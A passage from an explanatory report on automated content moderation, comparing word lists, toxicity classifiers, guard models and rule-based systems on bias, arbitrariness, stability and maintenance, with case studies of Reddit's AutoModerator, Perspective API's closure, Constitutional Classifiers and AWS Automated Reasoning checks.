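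Error rates also varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. The services tended to over-flag texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and most missed many hateful statements about disabled people. They did best on texts about women, which seems to contradict Wang and Song. But the studies tested different systems, and the texts about women in Hartmann's datasets may have been easier to classify than those about other groups.

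To isolate the effect of a group's name, the researchers replaced neutral terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority. The effect was largest and most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people. On a hate scale from 0 to 1, "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than its majority counterpart, while "LGBTQ+" scored 0.05 higher. With a threshold of 0.5, a difference of 0.24 could easily be enough to get a harmless post removed. Terms for Latin American people often scored lower than the majority term.

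Hartmann and colleagues also masked words in misjudged texts to estimate how much each word affected the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made the services more likely to judge harmless texts hateful, while "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass. In this respect, the services behaved rather like word lists, although there was no list for anyone to read.

Such estimates, however, depend on the explanation method. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied two methods to a toxicity classifier whose weights they could inspect. The masking method attributed verdicts to a few strong words, while a method that uses the model's gradients attributed them to many more. An auditor without access to the weights can't use the gradient method, so she has one fewer way to check her explanation.

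Newer systems also do poorly at recognising reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang tested eight systems on 300 posts that members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, as a word list containing the slurs would have, though it was designed for requests to chatbots. Agreement between the systems and the annotators was low, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No system exceeded 0.04 on the n-word.

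The auditors could attempt corrections only on systems that take instructions in the prompt. When they edited ShieldGemma's prompt to allow reclaimed slurs, its F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the edit could let some real abuse through.

Audits of commercial services can go out of date without warning. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes in how models moderated the same topics over time. Google is also closing one of the five services, Perspective API, which will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can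 repeat the old queries, but an archived word list and its script will still produce the same verdicts.

### What blocklists removed from the web

Companies that train language models also filter web pages, and some have used public blocklists. Anyone can reapply these lists, so researchers can study the removed pages directly. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) did this for C4, a large collection of web text whose builders dropped every page containing a listed word.

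The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Some pages in these other clusters may have deserved removal for other reasons, such as racist abuse, but the removal of medical pages shows that the list blocks more than pornography.

They then tested whether the list removed pages that mention particular identities more often than chance would predict. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

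PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

Suppose a list removes 5% of all pages but 15% of those that mention bisexual people. The ratio inside the brackets is then 3, and the PMI is positive. If removal had nothing to do with the mention, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0.

Mentions of sexual orientation had the highest PMI, above mentions of race or ethnicity. "Heterosexual" showed this pattern as well as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", so the list may be filtering sexual vocabulary in general. Even so, it would mostly affect sexual minorities if they discuss their orientation more often. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites two studies from 2021 showing that filters against pornography also remove LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

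A blocklist's harm is easy to miss when reading the list, but an auditor can trace it by deleting one word, rerunning the script and counting how many pages return. Bias in a learned filter is harder to trace. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes an audit that found GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing from larger, wealthier and more urban schools. The filter has no "rural school" entry to delete, and the auditors could find the pattern only because they knew which school each text came from.

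*AboutMe* (2024) used website creators' descriptions of themselves on "about" pages to group them by social characteristics, then compared whose pages rule-based and learned filters removed. This method works for both kinds of filter, but the auditor must be able to run them. *Toxicity of the Commons* points out that developers have often used proprietary classifiers, such as Google SafeSearch, which DeepMind used to filter the training data for its Gopher model.

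The choice between a word list and a model also affects how much text is removed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that a hate-speech word list removed less than 1% of sentences, while filters based on similarity to chosen documents removed between 11% and 45%. The filter that removed 45% compares text with a reference collection of web pages, and evidently measured quality or style. It left 69% of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful, so it was worse at removing them than random deletion, which would have left 55%.

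### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training a classifier involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A starting number called the random seed determines these choices. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate overall and still judge the same text differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they commonly call the group of roughly equally good models the Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviews this research.

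Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured the effect on toxicity classifiers. They started from the model behind the most accurate popular classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They trained it 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the original. Then they calculated two figures:

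- Arbitrariness is the share of texts on which at least two of the models disagree.
- Average pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that disagree on a text, averaged over all texts.

Here is an invented example with three models and the earlier clause against hateful comparisons.

| Text | Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catholics are vermin." | Block | Block | Block | Block | 0 of 3 |
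| "Time to call pest control, Catholics have moved in next door." | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow | 0 of 3 |
| "He called Catholics vermin, so I told him to leave." | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow | 2 of 3 |
| "The Catholic school's pet rats won a prize." | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow | 2 of 3 |
| "The Catholic paper reviewed a film about parasites." | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block | 2 of 3 |

Each model is right on three of the five texts. The models disagree on three texts, so arbitrariness is 3/5, or 60%. Average pairwise disagreement is (0 + 0 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 5, or 40%. Neither figure reflects the mistake in the second row, because all three models make it.

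For the 35 real models, arbitrariness was 34.2% and average pairwise disagreement was 8.3%. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of another classifier, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. On a typical disputed text, about 14% of the 35 models gave one verdict and 86% the other, so Gomez and colleagues exaggerate the uncertainty when they compare the models to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases. If the company replaced one of the 35 models with another, a user's post would have about an 8% chance of getting a different verdict.

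Arbitrariness also depends on how many models the researchers train, because additional models can only add disagreements, and on how close in accuracy models must be to count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes that tolerance as a choice that depends on the application. Pairwise disagreement is less sensitive to the number of models, so it is better for comparing studies.

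The original classifier correctly classified 83% of texts from ToxiGen, which it had been trained on, but only 58% to 68% of texts from three other datasets. Even on ToxiGen, the retrained models had an arbitrariness of 28.6%.

In the first experiment, the verdict depended on the seed for about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements, compared with about 30% of statements attacking women or men. In the second, the share for racist statements was more than twice the share for statements attacking women or men. A low share doesn't necessarily mean a group is well protected, since every model could miss the same statement, as in the second row of the example.

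Ambiguous texts explain only part of the disagreement. Models disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some where the annotators had been unanimous. This is the strongest support for the argument that the seed adds arbitrariness beyond the difficulty of the texts. A word list has no seed. Two editors following the same policy could still write different lists, but someone can compare the lists line by line and ask each editor to explain their choices.

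Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on recent guard models. The closest results come from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which trained each guard with three seeds and report that F1 scores barely changed between seeds. In the first paper, the standard deviation of F1 for classifying prompts was between 0.10 and 1.08 points.

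But models with similar scores can still disagree about individual texts. In the invented example, all three models have an F1 of 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero, yet any two of them disagree on 40% of the texts. The researchers could calculate arbitrariness from the verdicts of their existing models.

Comparing guards from different companies is not enough to audit them, because they follow inconsistent safety policies, as *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* instead gave several models the same policy, the one used by the social network Bluesky. The models usually agreed, and changing the level of detail in the instructions left 95% to 96% of each model's verdicts unchanged. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules, which gives a reviewer a place to start that is missing when two classifiers differ only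 in their seed.

### Verdicts that depend on the surrounding text

Asking the same model the same question again is easy but often uninformative. Three of the general models in Chance and Chang's audit gave virtually identical explanations in all three runs. This shows that their output is nearly deterministic, not that independent attempts would agree. Repetition is more useful when outputs are sampled. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of chatbots' refusals, estimates that a single run wrongly labels 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe.

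*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often six guard models changed their verdicts when a text was paraphrased. Llama Guard 3 changed 0.25% of its confident safe verdicts but 50% of its confident unsafe ones. The round 50% suggests that the unsafe group was small, so the exact rate is uncertain. The other five guards showed the same pattern, changing between 36% and 75% of their confident unsafe verdicts.

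Adding text around a message can also change the verdict. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and place them beside the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how a guard's verdicts change when it sees these documents too. The study compared verdicts from three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each question.

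Adding documents to the context changed the guards' verdicts on questions in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from about 3% to 24%, and their verdicts on assistants' answers in 8.4%. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Random passages also caused changes, so the effect doesn't depend on the documents being relevant. Asking gpt-oss to reason harder, or telling guards to take the context into account, helped only slightly.

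About 72% of the changed verdicts on questions went from correct to wrong. The guards had been right about most of these questions to begin with, so even random changes would mostly have introduced errors, and the 72% figure alone doesn't show that the documents systematically push the guards toward errors. The practical effect is still bad, because the share of harmful questions that the guards missed rose by about seven percentage points.

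A word list that checks only the user's question would be unaffected by retrieved passages. If the operator also ran it on those passages, one listed word in a Wikipedia article could block a harmless question, but the operator could see in the log which word caused the block.

Other users' messages can have a similar effect. To save money, some operators put many messages in one prompt and ask a language model to judge them all. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five small open models the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. When the models judged harmful comments and graded short answers, 11% to 22% of their decisions changed with the batch. Accuracy hardly changed, because new errors roughly balanced those that disappeared. For four larger models, 6% to 15% of decisions changed.

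When Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict from fifteen random batches, it still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. They recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Until operators do so, a user who wants to reproduce the removal of her comment needs the 24 other comments in the batch and their order, which a platform is unlikely to give her.

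## What deployed systems show about upkeep

A verdict can also change because the operator has rewritten the policy. Operators have to do this often because users keep inventing new scams, insults and ways around a filter. Every design makes some changes easy and others hard, and a change that is easy to make can be hard to check.

### One new scam, four designs

Suppose the bank decides to block requests for help making fake QR codes for parking meters, but to keep answering customers who want to spot them. Whichever check it uses, someone has to write both rules into the policy.

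| Design | What people change | What they should check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy and rules | The category, its definition and perhaps a rule or predicate | Contradictions, rules that never fire, and predicate answers on messages about QR codes |
| Trained classifier | The labelling guide, the labels and the weights | Error rates in every category, old and new, and the threshold |
| Embedding check | The example files and the threshold | Messages close to the new examples, and false refusals at the new threshold |
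| Policy in a prompt | A few lines of text | Whether the intended verdicts change and the others stay the same |

The taxonomy edit is small if the existing rules refer to payment fraud as a whole. But the model that evaluates the predicates may not classify a fake parking code as payment fraud, and an editor who rewords the predicate to fix this must retest it.

The classifier needs the most work. The bank has to collect examples of both kinds of request and relabel any old message that the new sentences reclassify. All the categories share the same weights, so retraining can also change verdicts on subjects that nobody meant to affect. In tests by Gomez and colleagues, even a new random seed changed some verdicts.

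Adding a dozen examples to an embedding check takes an afternoon at most, and rewriting a prompt takes minutes. But rewriting the prompt is less reliable, because guard models tested on edited policies often still gave the verdicts they had learned in training.

Testing takes about the same amount of work in all four designs, because each includes a learned model. If the bank wants to be 95% confident that the new version wrongly refuses fewer than one in 2,000 ordinary messages, it has to test about 6,000 of them and see no false refusals. If the new version catches all 50 requests for fake codes in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 6% at the same confidence level. Someone has to collect and label those messages even if the edit was one line long. Only a rule edit that doesn't change the predicates avoids some of this work.

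### Labels for every web page

The most ambitious explicit system, the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), relied on website owners to label their pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, designed it in the 1990s to help parents and teachers control what children could see. PICS provided a common format for rating services to publish their categories and for site owners or third parties to label pages, but it did not define harmful content. The browser compared a page's label with the limits a parent had set. Internet Explorer 3 was among the first browsers to support PICS.

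Many of the labels came from a scheme run by the Internet Content Rating Association, a non-profit. Site owners declared whether their pages contained nudity, sexual material, violence, bad language or chat. They could also declare a context such as art, so a museum could distinguish its paintings from pornography. The browser needed no classifier because site owners had already labelled the content.

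The W3C began work on a successor in 2007 and approved it in September 2009. The Protocol for Web Description Resources, or POWDER, let one label cover a whole group of addresses and recorded who had issued it. It also had a formal semantics, meaning that software could translate each label into the ontology language OWL and draw inferences from it. A label for a children's section would become a statement of this form:

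{pages whose address begins with example.org/kids} ⊆ {pages without violence}

A reasoner given a page's address can then derive that the page contains no violence. The inference is valid, but it depends entirely on the issuer's label being true. If a site owner labels a violent page as harmless, the reasoner starts from a false premise, and its logic cannot reveal the error.

Most websites never carried labels. The rating association closed its scheme in October 2010, about a year after POWDER's approval, and the W3C has since closed the working group. The main problem was probably that site owners had to do the work while parents got the benefit, and an owner with something to hide had no reason to be honest. Complexity probably mattered less, although one software company had offered a simpler self-rating scheme because people found PICS complicated. Parents also had to choose whether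 the browser should block unlabelled pages, which cut off most of the web, or allow them, which left most of the web unfiltered. A rule program faces the same choice when a message matches no category, but with web labels the choice applied to nearly every page.

### How moderators keep AutoModerator running

Unlike web labels, Reddit's AutoModerator came into wide use, perhaps because the people who write its rules themselves suffer when the rules fail. Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. One of these volunteers, Chad Birch, wrote AutoModerator in 2013, and Reddit made it an official feature in 2015. According to Reddit's transparency report, AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of all moderator removals.

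Moderators write its rules in a plain text format. An invented rule for a forum about banking might read:

```
body: ["card skimmer", "fake QR code"]
~title: ["how to spot"]
action: filter
action_reason: "possible fraud request"
```

The first two lines are checks, and the tilde reverses the second. A post has to pass both, so the rule holds posts that mention either phrase for a moderator, unless the title contains "how to spot". Checks can also use the age of an account, its reputation score or the number of complaints from users. Moderators can copy from a public library of common rules, but by default Reddit shows a community's own configuration only to its moderators, so a user whose post disappears can't read the rule that caught it.

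In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) studied Reddit's Automoderator by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that the tool reliably caught the words it was given, even in posts that were discussing those words. In 2016, for example, it would flag people discussing Donald Trump's comment about grabbing women, and they then had to ask a moderator to restore their posts.

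Moderators also used AutoModerator for more than finding forbidden words. Robert Peck, who moderated two large picture forums, told the magazine that it couldn't analyse images but could check their titles. It could also look for the parentheses that spam accounts often used, though that rule would stop working if spammers stopped using them.

In *ModSandbox*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined how rules go wrong by interviewing five moderators who configured AutoModerator themselves. The researchers found problems at every stage of the work.

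Before release, moderators could not estimate what a rule would do. Two of them tested rules by posting from spare accounts, which showed whether a rule caught the post they had in mind but not what else it would catch. After release, they noticed missed posts quickly because users reported them. Wrong removals were much harder to notice, because moderators learned of them only from user complaints or from a log that one moderator admitted to rarely reading. Between March and October 2018, about 17.4 million posts, or 22% of all submissions to Reddit, were removed. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, that would be 174,000 posts, and many of their authors would never have complained.

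Repairing a rule was also difficult. The moderator had to remember past mistakes, work out what the good posts had in common and express it as a pattern. Sometimes they couldn't tell which word had set off a rule. AutoModerator can log a reason for each action, as in the last line of the example, but moderators have to write and maintain these reasons, which don't identify the matching word.

Experienced moderators lost track of what the whole set of rules did, even though every rule was readable. This is awkward for anyone who expects explicit rules to be easy to audit. The fault was in the logging rather than the use of rules, because the software must have identified the string it matched and could have recorded it.

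Song and colleagues built a tool, ModSandbox, that fills this gap by running a draft rule on existing posts and highlighting each matching word. In one demonstration, a rule for posts containing "IT" and "engineer" caught more than 70% of the posts in a careers forum, which a moderator would want to know before switching the rule on. ModSandbox also uses embeddings to look for mistakes. The moderator collects some posts that the rule should catch, and the tool averages their embeddings. Posts close to this average that the rule doesn't catch are possible misses, and posts far from it that the rule does catch are possible false alarms.

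The researchers tested the tool with 20 active moderators and 595 posts from the careers forum. Everyone started with a basic system, then one group switched to ModSandbox while the other repeated the basic system, so that practice alone could not explain an improvement. Those who switched found errors more easily and wrote more consistent and precise rules. The study was small and used an invented community rule, and it doesn't show whether the better rules would need fewer repairs over the following year. But it does suggest that it is sensible to use a learned model to help people find faults in rules, and never to decide cases.

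*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on how people and bots interact, describes AutoModerator as adaptable and interpretable but concludes that it does not necessarily reduce moderators' workload. Moderators have to keep updating it as users change their behaviour and language, and they exchange many messages with people it has wrongly banned.

### Reddit's plan to replace keyword rules

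Reddit now wants to hand much of this work to a language model. In August 2026 it announced Rules Hub, which checks whether a post breaks the intent of a rule written in ordinary language. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement, but not its other functions. Reddit has promised not to change any existing enforcement until moderators have helped test the replacements.

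According to the company's description, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules to enforce automatically and whether a violation leads to review, filtering or removal. They can preview the results before enabling a rule and read logs afterwards. A preview would address the first problem Song and colleagues found, at least if it runs on real posts.

Rules Hub had been tested in more than 700 communities by the time of Reddit's announcement, and Reddit made it available to new ones. According to Android Authority (2026), Reddit did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, which presumably have the most rules to maintain. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, relays a complaint that Rules Hub could enforce only two of a community's eight rules. That is an anecdote about one community, and neither it nor Reddit's announcement gives an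 error rate.

If Rules Hub works as Reddit hopes, moderators will no longer need to list every new spelling of an insult. But they will have to watch for updates to the model behind Rules Hub, because an update could change how every community's rules apply even if no moderator has edited them.

### The closure of Perspective API

Researchers who used Jigsaw's Perspective API could not keep using an old version, and Jigsaw kept no public record of what had changed in each new one. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an earlier team submitted the same collection of prompts to a later version. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark, though the models' answers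 were the same.

Users of Perspective had only the scores and no word list to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the service had improved or just become more lenient.

Perspective API closes at the end of 2026. It stopped accepting new requests for access or higher quotas after February and offers no direct help with migration. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and 241 research papers have used or studied it, so the closure affects many people who never saw its code.

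As with embedding models, the old threshold doesn't carry over to another service. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores against a test set that, unlike real comment sections, was half toxic. An operator that switches needs to use its own messages to choose a new threshold for each language it supports. Running both services side by side would show which verdicts will change, but that will be impossible after December.

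Researchers need to save their old scores along with the date of each query, the threshold and the version, if they know it. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They published identifiers instead of the texts for legal and ethical reasons, so some entries will become useless if the original posts disappear. The archive covers only those texts, and nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new ones.

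The replacements each have drawbacks. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service has an endpoint that always uses the latest model, so the model could again change without notice. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because an operator can keep the same file indefinitely. For guard models that take their definition from a prompt, the operator must also save the prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that people rarely track prompt versions.

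Forum owners face the same decision with fewer resources. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for users of the forum software Discourse, people recommend moving to general language models. One forum owner replies that Gemini 2.0 Flash wasn't good enough for their community, and is told to try a newer version. That may well solve the problem, but the owner will have to test the new version too.

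Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build a shared replacement for Perspective that no single company can shut down. They say they can't estimate what it would cost. The replacement would need regular testing as language changes. Perspective was free for a decade, so its popularity doesn't show how much its users would pay for that maintenance.

### Written policies that generate training data

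*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a written policy to avoid much of the labelling that a classifier normally needs. The policy, called a constitution, lists categories of permitted and forbidden content. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests across these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Software varies the wording and format of these examples, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on the result.

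This ties the training data to the policy much more closely than in an ordinary classifier. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the category and generate new examples instead of asking annotators to review the old ones. They still have to retrain and test the classifier. If the generating model misinterprets a category, it will produce thousands of examples that don't match the policy.

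*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to a guard model with public weights. Its builders generated 1,259,451 records from a constitution. For each subcategory, they produced harmful prompts and matching harmless ones on the same sensitive subject, then varied both and filtered out poor examples.

| Kind of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a forbidden category | 602,769 | 47.9% |
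| Ordinary harmless messages | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The largest group of examples trains the model on what not to block. For the bank's new rule, it would include questions about how to recognise a fake QR code. A policy that listed only forbidden content would give the generating model no guidance on where those examples belong, so the constitution's list of permitted content matters at least as much as its list of forbidden content.

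The method lets an auditor trace each training example back to a category and check whether the example fits, provided the builder keeps the records. She still can't trace a verdict back to a clause, because the finished classifier runs without the constitution.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's latest figures. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and needed 40 times less computation than the company's baseline, a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on wrong refusals across all traffic. The rate could still be much higher among people whose work is close to the forbidden subjects.

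The company measured both numbers itself, and both describe running the system. Neither includes the cost of changing the constitution, generating a new set of examples, retraining and testing again. An operator who changes the policy every week would need to know the cost of an update, while one who handles a billion messages under a stable policy would care mostly about the running cost.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

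The AWS tool that reports conflicting rules is part of a service that turns written policies into formal logic and keeps using that logic after deployment. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced the service's general release after a preview. A customer uploads a document, and a language model extracts variables and rules from it. When the customer's assistant drafts an answer, a model translates the answer into values for those variables, and a solver checks whether those values contradict the rules.

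Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days, except for opened goods. The extracted rule might be:

```
refund_allowed  implies  days_since_purchase <= 30
                         and not item_opened
```

If the assistant tells a customer that she can return an opened blender after ten days, the translation sets `refund_allowed` and `item_opened` to true. Both can't be true under the rule, so the solver reports a contradiction and names the rule.

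AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends the service for subjects such as mortgage approval, insurance eligibility, zoning and employee benefits, where several definite conditions determine an outcome. The service checks only content related to the policy, so it can't detect off-topic messages, and it doesn't protect against attempts to manipulate the assistant. It returns findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to handle them. AWS tells customers to combine it with content filters and topic policies, which do block content.

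A successful proof covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may correctly find the statement valid under the rule as written, even though a teacher would object.

People therefore have to review the translation as well as the policy. The service reports how much of the source document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes another feature that lets reviewers compare each rule and variable with the original text. This helps because the person who understands the refund policy may not be able to read formal logic.

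Customers then need to test whether the rules allow and forbid the right combinations of values, and whether the model translates ordinary sentences into the right values. The service can write some of the translation tests itself, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) explains, which should reduce the work. But it generates them from the same document, so they are unlikely to cover a situation that the document's author didn't think of.

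A small edit to a policy can affect other parts of it. The shop might add a variable called `item_used` without noticing that it overlaps with `item_opened`. A model translating "I tried the blender once" could then set either variable, but the refund rule uses only one of them. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy*, a guide to editing policies with an AI assistant, warns that overlapping variables cause inconsistent translations and that changing a variable will probably require changes to the rules. Note's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, a summary of an Amazon post, describes an automatic repair tool that diagnoses failed tests and proposes new logic. A person has to approve each change, so she needs to understand what it does.

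Once the tests pass, the customer saves a version of the policy that nobody can alter and attaches it to the assistant. An auditor can then match each decision to a fixed set of rules, which was not possible with Perspective. The translation can still vary, because a model produces the values at run time.

All of these descriptions come from the seller, and they don't establish how often the translations are right. AWS charges for every validation request, even when the service reports that the text was too ambiguous to translate. Policies with more variables take longer to check, so a customer who adds variables to close gaps like the fake doctor's note will wait longer for each answer. The charge doesn't cover the time the customer's staff spend reviewing rules and writing tests, which AWS's guide doesn't estimate.

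## Studies of moderators and annotators

A professional moderator at Snapchat spends about 18 seconds on a post, while the person who reviews Amazon's extracted rules can spend an afternoon on them. An explanation makes a check easier to audit only if moderators can use it in the time they have, and researchers have tested people much less often than they have tested classifiers.

### Marking the words that break a rule

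Annotators usually give each post a single label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, argue that a model can't learn a policy from such labels alone. Suppose a model is trained on "Immigrants are parasites", labelled abusive, and "I love artists", labelled harmless, and then has to classify "Artists are parasites". The two training examples don't show whether the first post is abusive because of the insult or because of the group. The policy bans dehumanising comparisons based on a protected characteristic, and a profession isn't one, so this rule doesn't cover the post about artists.

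Their alternative, policy-aware annotation, borrows a format from software that interprets commands such as "Call John". The software identifies an intent (making a call) and fills slots with words from the command ("John" fills the slot for the person to call). In policy-aware annotation, each clause of the policy is an intent, and each condition in the clause is a slot. A post breaks the clause if annotators can fill every slot with words from the post, unless the writer rejects the hateful message.

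| Post | Target | Protected characteristic | Dehumanising comparison | Rejection of the message | Breaks the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are parasites" | Immigrants | Immigrants | are parasites | None | Yes |
| "Artists are parasites" | Artists | None | are parasites | None | No |
| "Women like me are scum? Shut up" | Women | Women | are scum | Shut up | No |

A slot does the same job as a predicate in a rule program, but it also records which words support the answer.

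The resulting dataset, PLEAD, contains 3,535 English posts, about a quarter of them harmless. People originally wrote the posts to fool a classifier, so most of the harmless ones either lack only one slot or reject a hateful message. Three annotators marked each post. The researchers measured agreement between two annotators by dividing the length of their shared word sequence by the length of the longer marking. If one marks "are parasites" and the other only "parasites", the score is 50%.

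In posts that broke the rule against dehumanisation, agreement between annotators averaged 76% for the protected characteristic slot, 63% for the target and 51% for the comparison. In another group of posts, agreement on the derogatory opinion slot averaged 46%. Some of these low scores are misleading. When one post claimed that homosexuality would end the family and lead to legal paedophilia, annotators who marked different halves of the sentence scored zero, though both halves are derogatory. An expert reviewed half of the annotations and, in hateful posts, approved 91% to 99% of them, depending on the slot.

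But approving someone else's marking is easier than producing the same one independently. The annotators of hateful posts also knew in advance which rule the post broke and whom it targeted. The figures therefore show that people can find the relevant words once they know the verdict, but not that two people would reach the same verdict.

Calabrese and colleagues then trained BART to fill the slots, and a fixed rule derived the verdict from the filled slots. The model's F1 was 53% for the complete set of slots and words, and it got every slot and word exactly right for only 14% of posts. On whether a post was hateful, its F1 was 75%, compared with about 80% for RoBERTa, a standard classifier trained on the same posts.

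But the ordinary classifier's results depended on its random seed, as did those of the classifiers that Gomez and colleagues tested. Two of its five versions had the same F1, yet one correctly classified 63% of HateCheck's positive statements about groups and the other 23%.

Simple software could catch some of BART's mistakes by rejecting any target that doesn't appear in the post. For example, BART once gave the target as "apes" for a post about keeping foxes away from pets. In other cases, it attached an insult to the wrong group, which a reviewer could notice only by reading the post.

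### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether tagging words in a post helps professional moderators. Each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the general policy clause that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged words, such as "are parasites" tagged as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three conditions and the posts used in each varied between moderators.

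| | General clause | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | 0.02 seconds more, not significant | 1.34 seconds less |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who consistently used the explanation | 2 | 15 |

The tags reduced the average time by 7.4%, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts that would otherwise take four hours. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either condition. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags.

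All three moderators who became slower with the tags had seen them in the first round. Nearly half of the 25 moderators said the posts differed from those they usually review, so they probably needed time to adjust. This adjustment period is unlikely to have produced the benefit of the tags, because the tags came first slightly more often than the other conditions did.

The result suggests that showing a reviewer which words meet which condition helps her more than naming a category. Llama Guard's codes only name a category and LEG only highlights words, while the tags connect the two. But the experiment didn't test highlighting without labels, so some or all of the benefit could have come from the highlighting. The moderators also knew the policy well, and 20 of them looked at the general clause only when in doubt. A new moderator might find the clause more useful.

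The tags were also better than any available model could have produced. The best model, BART, had an F1 of 53%, and the researchers feared that its errors would hide the effect of correct explanations, so they used the human annotations from PLEAD and added errors deliberately. In each set of 800 posts, 80 were harmless posts explained as policy violations, and another 80 were hateful posts with a wrong explanation. To make a harmless post look hateful, the researchers might delete a tag, such as the one on "Shut up" in the third example above.

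Current language models could probably fill the slots much better than BART did. But the time saving depends on how often the tags are right, because moderators who keep finding mistakes may stop looking at the tags. Some of the 25 moderators complained about inaccurate tags even though 80% were correct.

Accuracy on the two groups of posts with wrong explanations didn't change significantly either. This is encouraging but a weak test of whether moderators catch a system's errors. Posts in the second group were hateful anyway, so a moderator who believed the wrong explanation would still have given the right verdict. Only the 80 harmless posts could show whether the tags had misled a moderator. The researchers had also told moderators to judge the post, not the explanation. Detecting errors is a different skill from working faster, and it remains almost untested in professional moderators.

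### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

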